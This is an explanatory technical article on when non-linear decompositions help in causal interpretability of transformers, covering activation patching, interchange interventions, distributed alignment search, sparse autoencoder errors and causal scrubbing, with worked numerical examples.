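# When non-linear decompositions are worth their extra complexity in causal interpretability of transformers

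## How can a transformer's computation be split into parts and tested by intervention?

Causal interpretability is a way of studying neural networks by experiment. Researchers split a network's computation into parts, make a claim about what one part does, change that part while the network runs, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Causal interpretability is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to understand how networks produce their outputs.

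Every such experiment requires first choosing what counts as a part. Most researchers choose a linear split, in which the parts add up to the original. In theory, though, a part can be any function of the network's internal numbers, and parts can recombine by multiplication or through a curved change of coordinates. These non-linear splits can describe computations that a sum describes badly. But they take more work to fit, run and interpret, and they make it easier for the researcher to find a pattern that the network does not use. Whether they are worth the added complexity depends on how transformers work and on the results of the experiments.

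### The running sum inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it holds a vector, or list of numbers, which each layer updates. An activation is this vector at one layer and position for a given input.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in a way that most later work has adopted. At each position runs a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and researchers call all of these components. A component reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. No component overwrites the stream, so at any depth:

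stream after layer L = embedding + all attention head outputs up to layer L + all MLP outputs up to layer L

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector *h* by a matrix W₁, usually into a much larger space, applies a non-linear function σ to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. With bias vectors b₁ and b₂, the output is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. For σ, the original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers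 and turns negative ones into zero.

So the stream is a sum, but its terms are non-linear functions of what was in the stream before. Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. This leaves the sum itself intact, but the component's input is not strictly a linear function of the stream. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations because, apart from the varying scale factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

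### The computation as a graph

Researchers represent the network as a computational graph so that they can specify exactly which part an experiment changes. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023), the graph's nodes are functions, its edges are the values passed between them, and it has no cycles. A circuit is a part of this graph that a researcher thinks is responsible for some behaviour.

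One network has many graphs. Take their example of a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. After the first layer the sum is A(x) = f₀(x) + x, and the final output is f₁(A(x)) + A(x). A graph with a single node for A is perfectly correct. But one can also substitute the first equation into the second:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x now appears four times, once for each path from input to output, and a researcher can change one copy and leave the other three alone. This finer graph lets researchers make narrower claims, such as that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. However, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

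### Three interventions on one prompt

The prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", from the same paper, illustrates the experiments well. Given only the token "N", the language model GPT-2 spreads its probability over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given the full prompt, it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

Elhage and colleagues explained this kind of repetition with two attention heads that work in sequence. At the position of "athan", the first head writes into the stream that the preceding token was "N". At the final "N", the second head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the position of "athan" and copies "athan" into the prediction.

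To test whether the induction head's output at the last position carries the token to be repeated, a researcher can overwrite that vector and let the rest of the network run. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the procedure as computing every earlier node as usual, setting the chosen node to the replacement value, and computing everything later from the altered value. A narrower version changes the value along a single edge, so that one later component receives the replacement and the others still receive the original.

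The experimenter must still choose what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on another input drawn from the dataset. If the replacement lowers the probability of "athan", the head mattered on this prompt.

An interchange intervention can use the same code as resampling, but the researcher chooses the second input on purpose and predicts a particular result. For example, the second input could be "Nancy and Mary went to the store. N". If the head's output carries the token that followed the earlier "N", then copying that output from the Nancy run into the Nathan run should make the network continue with "ancy". *Look Before You Leap* (2023) writes this as M(x | A ← A(x′)), the output of model M on input x when node A takes the value it has on input x′. Researchers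 usually resample parts they believe are irrelevant and predict no change, whereas they use interchange to test a claim about the content of a part they believe matters.

The value used to replace a component's activation can change whether the component appears to matter. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeros and random noise can push a network into states it never reaches on real text. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations by resampling, raises the same concern about means, because the average of many real activations may not resemble any of them. It also describes a toy network with three modules that normally relies on the first two. Because modules were switched off at random during training, the network uses the third whenever the second outputs zero. Setting the second module's output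 to zero therefore barely changes performance, and the module appears unimportant. Replacing that output with its value from another input lowers performance, because the network still uses the second module instead of switching to the third.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a real example of this in GPT-2 small. On texts where a number stood before a hyphen, the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they corrupted the input to one attention head, that share fell to 82.5%. When they patched the head with values from another text that also had a number in that place, it stayed at 88.0%. They guess that the head helps register that a number is present. The second experiment kept a number in that place, so it could not detect this role. Both results are valid because the experiments measure different effects, so a report that a head "doesn't matter" means little unless it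 states what replaced the head's output.

Such tests also produce a score. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple two-head explanation of repetition by resampling every path into the induction heads that the explanation leaves out. A score of 100% means the altered network has the same loss (prediction error) as the original on every example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than the claim that the induction heads are irrelevant. The simple explanation scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they added paths that carry a token's information to the induction heads through first-layer heads, including heads that attend to the token itself.

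A high score when the other parts are resampled shows that the chosen parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but other parts may also be involved. For example, if a behaviour comes from a majority vote among identical heads, any majority of them will pass the test alone.

### When an algorithm and a network respond alike

Interchange interventions let researchers test whether a network follows a whole hypothesized algorithm. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, hypothesized to add the first two, store their sum, and then add the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm's intermediate sum is 4 and its answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the 4 in the first run, the algorithm answers 9 + 5 = 14. To test the network, researchers take the hidden unit that supposedly holds the intermediate sum, copy its activation from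 the second run into the first, and check whether the network also answers 14.

If the two agree under all such swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to corresponding interventions in the same way. The two rarely agree on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can give the correct output on every ordinary input and still have low IIA, because it computes that output differently from the algorithm.

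### One function, many splits

Two computations are extensionally equal if they give the same output on every input, whatever their inner steps. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats it as always legitimate to explain an extensionally equal rewrite of a network in place of the network itself. Transformer research has relied on such rewrites from the start. The original description of an attention layer concatenates the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the layer's output into a sum of separate head outputs without changing its value. Only the second form has separate head outputs that a researcher can ablate one at a time in the residual stream.

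One can also write an activation as its projection onto a subspace plus the remainder, or as its average plus the deviation from that average. More generally, one can take any function φ meant to predict a component's output and write the output as φ plus an error term. This identity holds however poorly φ predicts the output, so extensional equality is not evidence for a particular split. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix points out that a giant lookup table of the network's answers is also extensionally equal to the network.

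Intervening can distinguish between splits that reproduce a component's output equally well. Suppose a component outputs 5 on one input and 2 on another, and two researchers each split its output into a function of the input plus an error. Researcher A's function gives 4 and 3, which leaves errors of 1 and −1. Researcher B's gives 5 and 1, which leaves errors of 0 and 1. Without intervention, both splits reproduce 5 and 2 exactly. Each researcher then claims that the error is unimportant and tests this by resampling it, putting the second input's error into the first run. A's component now outputs 4 − 1 = 3 and B's outputs 5 + 1 = 6. Because the rest of the network receives different values, the two claims can succeed or fail separately. The choice of split is therefore part of the hypothesis being tested.

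### Two ways for a split to be non-linear

In this literature, "linear" can describe two separate properties of a decomposition. The first is that each part is computed by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix, as in a projection, rather than by applying an arbitrary function. The second is that the parts are added to recover the activation, rather than combined in some other way.

In a linear decomposition, each part is a linear function of the activation, and the parts add up to the activation. The split of the residual stream into component outputs is also called linear. A head's output is not a linear function of the stream, but the outputs add, and the architecture already defines them, so nobody has to choose a function. In a non-linear decomposition, the parts are arbitrary functions of the activation, or they recombine by something other than addition. In the table, *a* is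 the activation.

| Split | How one gets the parts | How they recombine |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a subspace: a = Pa + (a − Pa) | Linear: multiply by a fixed matrix P | Addition |
| Sparse autoencoder: a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error | Non-linear: a small trained network computes the coefficients z; the directions d are fixed | Addition |
| Chosen function plus error term: a = φ + (a − φ) | Arbitrary: the researcher picks φ | Addition |
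| Product of two factors: a = length × direction | Non-linear: the length is the root of a sum of squares | Multiplication |
| Invertible non-linear map: a = τ⁻¹(b₁, b₂) | Non-linear: τ turns a into new coordinates b₁ and b₂ | Undo the map |

The second row causes the most confusion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. Barez and colleagues describe the result as sparse linear features, and researchers class SAEs as linear tools. The sum is linear in its coefficients, but the coefficients are not a linear function of the activation. An SAE computes each one by a multiplication, a shift and a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Suppose the multiplication gives 0.4 and the shift is −0.5. The total is negative, so the coefficient is 0. If the activation doubles,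 the total becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and so does the coefficient. A linear function would have kept it at 0. Anyone who uses SAE results to argue that "linear methods" succeed or fail should therefore say whether they mean the linear sum or the non-linear way its coefficients are computed.

How the parts recombine determines how swapping one changes the activation. If the parts are added, the activation changes by the difference between the new value and the old, whatever the other parts are, but if they are multiplied, the change also depends on the other factors. For example, replacing a factor of 2 with 4 raises the product by 6 if the other factor is 3, and by 20 if it is 10. Attention heads contain products like this because they multiply attention weights by values.

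The last row is the most general. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a form of interchange intervention for it, which translates the activation into new coordinates, replaces one coordinate with its value on the second input, and translates back. Researchers call the translation an alignment map when they match some of the new coordinates to a variable of an algorithm. In practice the map is most often a rotation, which a method called distributed alignment search finds by training. The definition requires the map to be invertible, but the map doesn't have to be linear.

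A two-number activation is enough to show the difference. The activation is (3, 10) on the first input and (1, 5) on the second. Swapping the first number directly gives (1, 10). The invertible map from (u, v) to (u, v − u²) turns the first activation into (3, 1). Swapping in the second input's first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and mapping back gives (1, 2), so changing one coordinate has changed both of the original numbers. If the network does store its information along such a curve, (1, 2) is the correct counterfactual and (1, 10) is meaningless. If it does not, (1, 2) is an artifact of the map.

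### What "more complex" can mean

A complaint that some decomposition is too complex may refer to any of four costs, and they do not always rise together.

The number of parameters to fit is the easiest kind of complexity to count. For activations of 1,000 numbers, a single direction has 1,000 parameters and a full rotation has about 500,000. An SAE with 16 dictionary entries per activation dimension has 16,000 entries, each with 1,000 encoder weights and 1,000 decoder weights, for a total of 32 million.

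Freedom to choose the split is harder to measure and probably more dangerous. Splitting a vector into length and direction involves no fitting. A hand-written φ may have no trained parameters either, but a researcher who tried fifty candidates and kept the best had plenty of freedom that the parameter count doesn't reflect. A similar problem arises with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept off an activation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only whether the activation contains the information in any form. Even a successful simple probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found.

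Running the experiments also takes resources. Path patching needs two inputs per test, causal scrubbing generally uses more, and fine-grained graphs multiply the number of possible tests. Barez and colleagues also list researcher time and slower iteration as drawbacks of mechanistic work in general, linear or not.

Finally, an explanation can be hard for people to understand. For neurons that respond to several unrelated things, the *Causal scrubbing* appendix proposes rewriting the network so that each part has one meaning, with an error term for the rest. It acknowledges that the explanation then has to be as large as the expanded network. A form that is easier to understand can also be less efficient to compute. Elhage and colleagues merge pairs of an attention head's matrices because the merged form shows more plainly what the head does, but they note that running a transformer this way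 would be "horribly inefficient".

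## What do linear decompositions capture, and what do they miss?

The linear decomposition that takes the least compute expresses the residual stream as the sum of the model components' outputs. Researchers can use this sum to calculate how far each attention head and MLP layer pushed the model towards a particular next token.

### From component outputs to a token's score

After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model computes the logit of token t by normalising the stream and taking the dot product of the result with a learned vector u_t, the token's unembedding direction. Without the normalisation, each component's share of the logit would be the dot product of its output with u_t.

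Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers, divides by their standard deviation s, and multiplies by learned weights g. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by g are both linear, so they can be applied to each component separately. Dividing by s is not, because s depends on all the components at once. The usual solution is to record s during the ordinary run and then treat it as a constant. With c_k for the output of component k, and ⊙ for multiplying two vectors number by number:

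share of component k = (c_k − mean of c_k) · (g ⊙ u_t) / s

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. To study why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", they replace u_t with u_Mary − u_John.

For the run that produced s, the shares add up to the logit exactly, apart from fixed bias terms. Freezing s causes errors only when someone uses the shares to predict the effect of a change. Suppose head A writes 8 in the direction of "Mary", head B writes 4, and s is 4. Their shares are 2 and 1, so deleting A should leave 1. But deleting A also makes the stream smaller. If s falls to 2, B's share rises to 4/2 = 2, twice the predicted value. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) therefore calls the decomposition "marginal rather than exact".

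### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known explanation built on this sum is of how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because there the correct name needs a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

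Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output in turn with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. Three heads in the last layers clearly supported the correct name. They then projected these heads' outputs onto the directions of the two names. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They left the final normalisation out of these projections because approximating it was complicated and gave similar results.

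They called these heads name movers and then looked for the heads that influence them. The full circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this information to change the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead. When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

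The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should make the model prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again raised the rate of this error from 0.7% to 23%.

The sum of head outputs shows that a name mover wrote "Mary", but not why it attended to "Mary", which depends on a product of queries and keys followed by a softmax. Wang and colleagues also did not explain the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour.

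A head's share was also a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. To check whether the circuit was complete, the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect.

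### Freezing attention and MLPs as well

Chen and colleagues extended the frozen sum to the whole network. Like an attention head, an MLP layer outputs a weighted sum. It adds up one fixed output vector per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation. In both cases, the non-linear step is computing the weights. Recording these weights during the ordinary run and holding them constant makes every output a linear function of the values.

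Each score that determined the weights depends on the stream, so it also splits into a sum over earlier components. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and Chen and colleagues split one of these at a time while keeping the other whole. They start with each component's share of the final logit and divide it among the earlier components that fed it, repeating this until every share is assigned to the input tokens. This gives a single linear graph from one run, without training or intervention.

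They tested this graph in three ways. First, they ranked its connections by strength and by the damage from cutting them, in five Pythia models (an open family of language models) with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, the two rankings had correlations between 0.72 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the graph orders connections correctly, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether it predicts the size of the damage.

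Second, they checked whether the graph recovers the indirect-object circuit. They traced credit back from the name movers over 100 prompts, leaving out heads in layer 0, the first layer. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but only 10 among the inputs to their keys. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by intervening.

The third test measured how well the graph ranks input tokens. On 300 sentences, they removed tokens in order of credit, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two probability curves. The graph scored 0.085, random order scored −0.001, and the existing method Information Flow Routes scored 0.084. The graph therefore ranks tokens about as well as Information Flow Routes, and its advantage is that the same graph can be used to answer all three questions.

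The graph's results for layer 0 differed from those of causal methods. It assigned heads there a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt involved the task. One of them accounted for 13.1% of the credit flowing into the name movers on indirect-object prompts, and 16.7% on control prompts in which no name was repeated. The strongest S-inhibition head accounted for just 1.5%, and 0.6% on the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias term, a constant that later computation needs but that carries no information about the task. They could see this only by comparing the two sets of prompts, and they acknowledge that some tasks have no suitable control.

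The linear graph also needed a non-linear correction. When positive and negative shares nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes the credit extremely large. The correction sets a lower limit on the size of that sum. Without it, the token ranking was no better than chance in a check on 15 prompts.

### Directions within a head

A whole attention head may be too coarse a unit to analyze. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers using singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple maps that each read one direction and write one direction. A head's query-key matrix yields 64 of these maps. The researchers trained a mask between 0 and 1 for each map, aiming to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. When a mask removed a direction from a head's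 output or an MLP layer, they replaced the direction's value with its value on an altered prompt.

In the table, KL divergence measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original's (0 means identical). Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the two models give the same answer.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
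| Number greater than an earlier one | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. That seems fair for pronouns, where accuracy fell from 77% to 75%, but less so for indirect objects, where it fell from 79% to 70%. An exact match of 0.33 also seems too low to call faithful.

They also found that one of the name movers does several things. One of its directions separates names from action words such as "went", another responds strongly to names, and a third responds mostly to the first token of the text. The researchers based these labels on activations and say their method does not yet establish what each direction causes. They had better causal evidence for pronouns, where changing the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she" reliably flipped the model's choice.

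### Distributed alignment search

Singular value decomposition takes its directions from the weights, so they may not match any variable a researcher cares about. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) because earlier interchange interventions swapped whole neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons.

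They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the input by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The input (0, 1) gives hidden numbers −0.34 and 0.94, and the input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first hidden number from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". If that number stored p, the copy would have made both p and q true, and the output would have been "true".

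Undoing the rotation first turns the hidden numbers into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 1) gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28. The total is now 0.08, and the network correctly answers "true". This shows that the network stores p separately, but not in a single neuron.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles and whose transpose Rᵀ undoes it. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both activations, takes k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

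h_new = Rᵀ( M R h_source + (I − M) R h_base )

Here M is a diagonal matrix with ones for the k swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The formula rearranges to

h_new = h_base + RᵀMR (h_source − h_base)

RᵀMR projects onto a k-dimensional subspace. DAS therefore splits the activation linearly into a projection and a remainder, then replaces the projection with the source's projection.

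To train R, the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and records its answer. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and that answer, summed over many pairs of inputs, so it is low when the network gives the algorithm's answer a high probability. Gradient descent updates only R, not the network's weights. The final score, IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. The researcher still has to choose the layer and k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the search over k with a learned mask. Geiger and colleagues note that the method would also work with non-linear invertible maps, but these would be harder to implement efficiently.

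They first tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesized algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search for alignments with groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. These are the best of three runs, measured on training data.

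In the same network, IIA fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, which is chance. The network may have already combined the two variables by then, or it may still keep them separate in a form that no rotation can isolate. DAS alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A perfect IIA doesn't settle what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues obtained an IIA of 1.00 when using BERT to classify whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the subspace seemed to store whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation within this subspace isolated the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held the identities of both words, and swapping both also swaps the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, so that network does seem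 to store the relation itself.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So given enough dimensions, even a linear search can find structure that training did not create.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error

DAS can find only variables that a researcher has already hypothesized, while sparse autoencoders don't need a hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) treats the two methods as closely related because both produce features spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

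An SAE computes its coefficients z from an activation x and then rebuilds the activation:

z = σ( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned too. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. One common design keeps the largest few coefficients, and another keeps any above a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error between x and SAE(x), usually with an added penalty for using many directions. One typical SAE has about 16,000 directions and uses around 60 for each activation.

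SAEs account for much of the variance in activations, but they always leave an error, x − SAE(x). As researchers make SAEs larger, this error shrinks towards a floor above zero. One possible reason is that the model stores some information in a form that a sparse sum of directions can't express.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in the language models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On 150,000 of them they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, and they tested it on the rest. This splits the error in two:

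linear error = Bx

non-linear error = (x − SAE(x)) − Bx

The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Surprisingly, much of what an SAE misses is therefore a simple function of the activation. The linear part shrank as SAEs got larger, as one would expect if larger SAEs learn directions that smaller ones lack. In the middle layers, the non-linear part stayed roughly constant across SAE sizes when the number of active directions was fixed. In other layers it seemed to shrink somewhat, though that comparison included fewer SAEs.

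Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The model uses both parts. When the researchers added either one back to the original SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the part's size.

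An SAE is a non-linear function, so it can produce non-linear errors even when all the model's features are linear. The non-linear part of its error is therefore not necessarily made up of non-linear features. For example, if an activation has a single linear feature of strength w, an SAE might output w when w is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the errors are then 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0, which no linear function of w can produce.

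Engels and colleagues think this kind of error makes up most of the non-linear part. In their model, the total error has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, dense information that no sparse sum can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces in the features it has learned. To test whether their split can separate these, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, for which the true features are known. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate dense information, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its own mistakes. The estimated non-linear error had a correlation of 0.90 with noise in the output but only 0.14 with noise in the activations. A similar test worked less well on sums of random vectors, so the test depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

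Engels and colleagues tested whether a weak encoder causes the SAE's errors by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search for better coefficients. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the non-linear part hardly changed. Either the encoder is not the main cause, or this search does not fix what is wrong with it. The dictionary directions could still be slightly off, or some of the remaining error could be dense information.

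The split can also miss non-linear features that do exist. Suppose a model stores the days of the week around a circle, and an SAE fails to learn that circle at all. If nothing else occupies the circle's plane, the missing part is the activation's projection onto that plane. A projection is linear, so the whole circle would count as linear error.

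## How does a non-linear rewrite of one component work?

A researcher who suspects that a component computes a particular non-linear function can write the function down, subtract its prediction from the component's real output, and test whether the difference matters. This doesn't require a search for directions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allowed for this in causal scrubbing, its method for testing explanations of a network by resampling activations.

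### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al.) defines a hypothesis as two graphs and a matching between them. The graph G describes the network's full computation, and the graph I, for interpretation, describes a simpler computation that people can understand. The matching assigns each node of I to a node of G, and every connection in I must also exist in G. Researchers may first replace G with any extensionally equal rewrite, meaning one that gives the same output for every input.

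In one example, the network receives three numbers. The researcher thinks that node A computes whether the first number is above 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. The researcher also thinks that node C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, swapping A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) for its activation on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't affect the network's behavior, because the first number is above 3 in both. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input shouldn't affect the behavior either.

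Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output. For each node that feeds it and appears in I, draw another input that agrees with the reference on that node's feature. For D, this means any input that gives the same answer to "is at least one of the first two numbers above 3?"
3. For the nodes that feed it but don't appear in I, draw one input completely at random.
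4. Move back to each node from step 2, treat its newly drawn input as the reference, and repeat until every path reaches the network's input.
5. Run the network on this mixture of inputs and compute the loss against the label of the original reference.

A component that lies on several paths runs once per path, each time on different data.

The graph I only determines which inputs are interchangeable. As Chan and colleagues point out, the matching doesn't specify how a value such as "true" translates into an activation, so the basic test doesn't check this either.

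The score compares the scrubbed network's loss with two others. L_model is the loss of the unaltered network, and L_random is its loss after the researcher shuffles which output goes with which label:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

A perfect explanation scores 100%, and a claim that the inputs and outputs are unrelated scores 0%. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%. *Causal scrubbing* describes the score in its appendix as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and says it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

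### A function plus an error

To test a guess about an MLP layer, the researcher picks a function f and rewrites the layer as:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

One way to test the claim that the error doesn't matter is to keep f(x) for the current input x but replace its error with the error on a random input x′, so that the later layers receive f(x) + MLP(x′) − f(x′).

The function can be as simple as a projection onto one direction, an example from Kshitij Sachan, a Redwood researcher who contributed to early versions of the method. It can also be a formula that predicts the activation from a property of the input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recommends this especially for numerical quantities. One likely reason is that ordinary scrubbing needs a second input with the same value of the feature, and when the feature is a number with many possible values, the dataset may not contain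 one. With a formula, the researcher can calculate the predicted activation directly.

To see what such a test measures, suppose a component computes the logical AND of two bits, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The linear function with the smallest squared error is f = −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2.

| x₁, x₂ | AND | f | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
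| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The variance of AND is 3/16 and the variance of f's error is 1/16, so f explains 2/3 of the variance. When the researcher resamples the error, half the time it keeps the same sign and the output stays the same. Otherwise the output moves by 1/2, which is a squared error of 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/8.

Shuffling the component's whole output would give a loss of 3/8, so the loss recovered is (3/8 − 1/8) / (3/8), or 2/3 again. The two figures always agree if the loss is the squared difference from the component's original output, because replacing a part of that output with an independent value gives an average loss of twice that part's variance. Scrubbing therefore gives the same information as an ordinary regression when the loss is measured at the component itself.

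Resampling the error gives new information when the researcher measures the loss after the later layers. Suppose the next layer outputs "true" whenever it receives more than 0.6. With a resampled error, it is wrong only on the input (1, 1), where it receives 1/2 instead of 1 half the time, so it is wrong in 1/8 of all cases. If the cut-off is 0.4 instead, it is wrong half the time on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is 1/4 of all cases. The function f and its error are the same in both networks, but resampling the error causes twice as many wrong outputs in the second.

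The researcher could also choose f = x₁ · x₂. The error is then zero on every input and the loss recovered is 100%, but f is just another way of writing AND. The same is possible for any layer, since f can be an exact copy of it. A more complicated f can therefore score higher even when it explains nothing, whether the researcher trains it or writes it by hand. A high score is informative only if f is simpler than the component or shows the researcher something new about it.

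An error also doesn't have to be small to be harmless on average. Suppose a neuron outputs (cx₁ + dx₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are features. This expands to c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂. The first two terms each depend on one feature, and the last is interference between them. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats such interference as an error term. Resampling it moves the mistakes it causes to different examples but leaves the average loss roughly unchanged. This no longer holds if another part of the network compensates for the interference, because the correction then reaches the wrong examples.

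### A product of two functions

In the comments under *Causal scrubbing*, one reply gives a product as another exact rewrite that the method allows:

MLP(x) = h(x) · g(x)

The researcher can then scrub h and g separately. Some MLP designs, known as gated layers, multiply two functions by construction.

For AND, the factors are h = x₁ and g = x₂. The researcher claims that h depends only on the first bit and g only on the second. To test this, they take h from another input with the same x₁ and g from a third input with the same x₂. The output never changes, so the loss recovered is 100%. Splitting f = x₁ · x₂ this way lets the researcher make a falsifiable claim about what each part contains, which treating f as a single block does not.

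Suppose the researcher wrongly claims that g doesn't matter and replaces it with its value on a random input. If x₁ is 0, the output stays 0 whatever g is. If x₁ is 1, the output changes half the time. The mean squared error over all inputs is 1/4.

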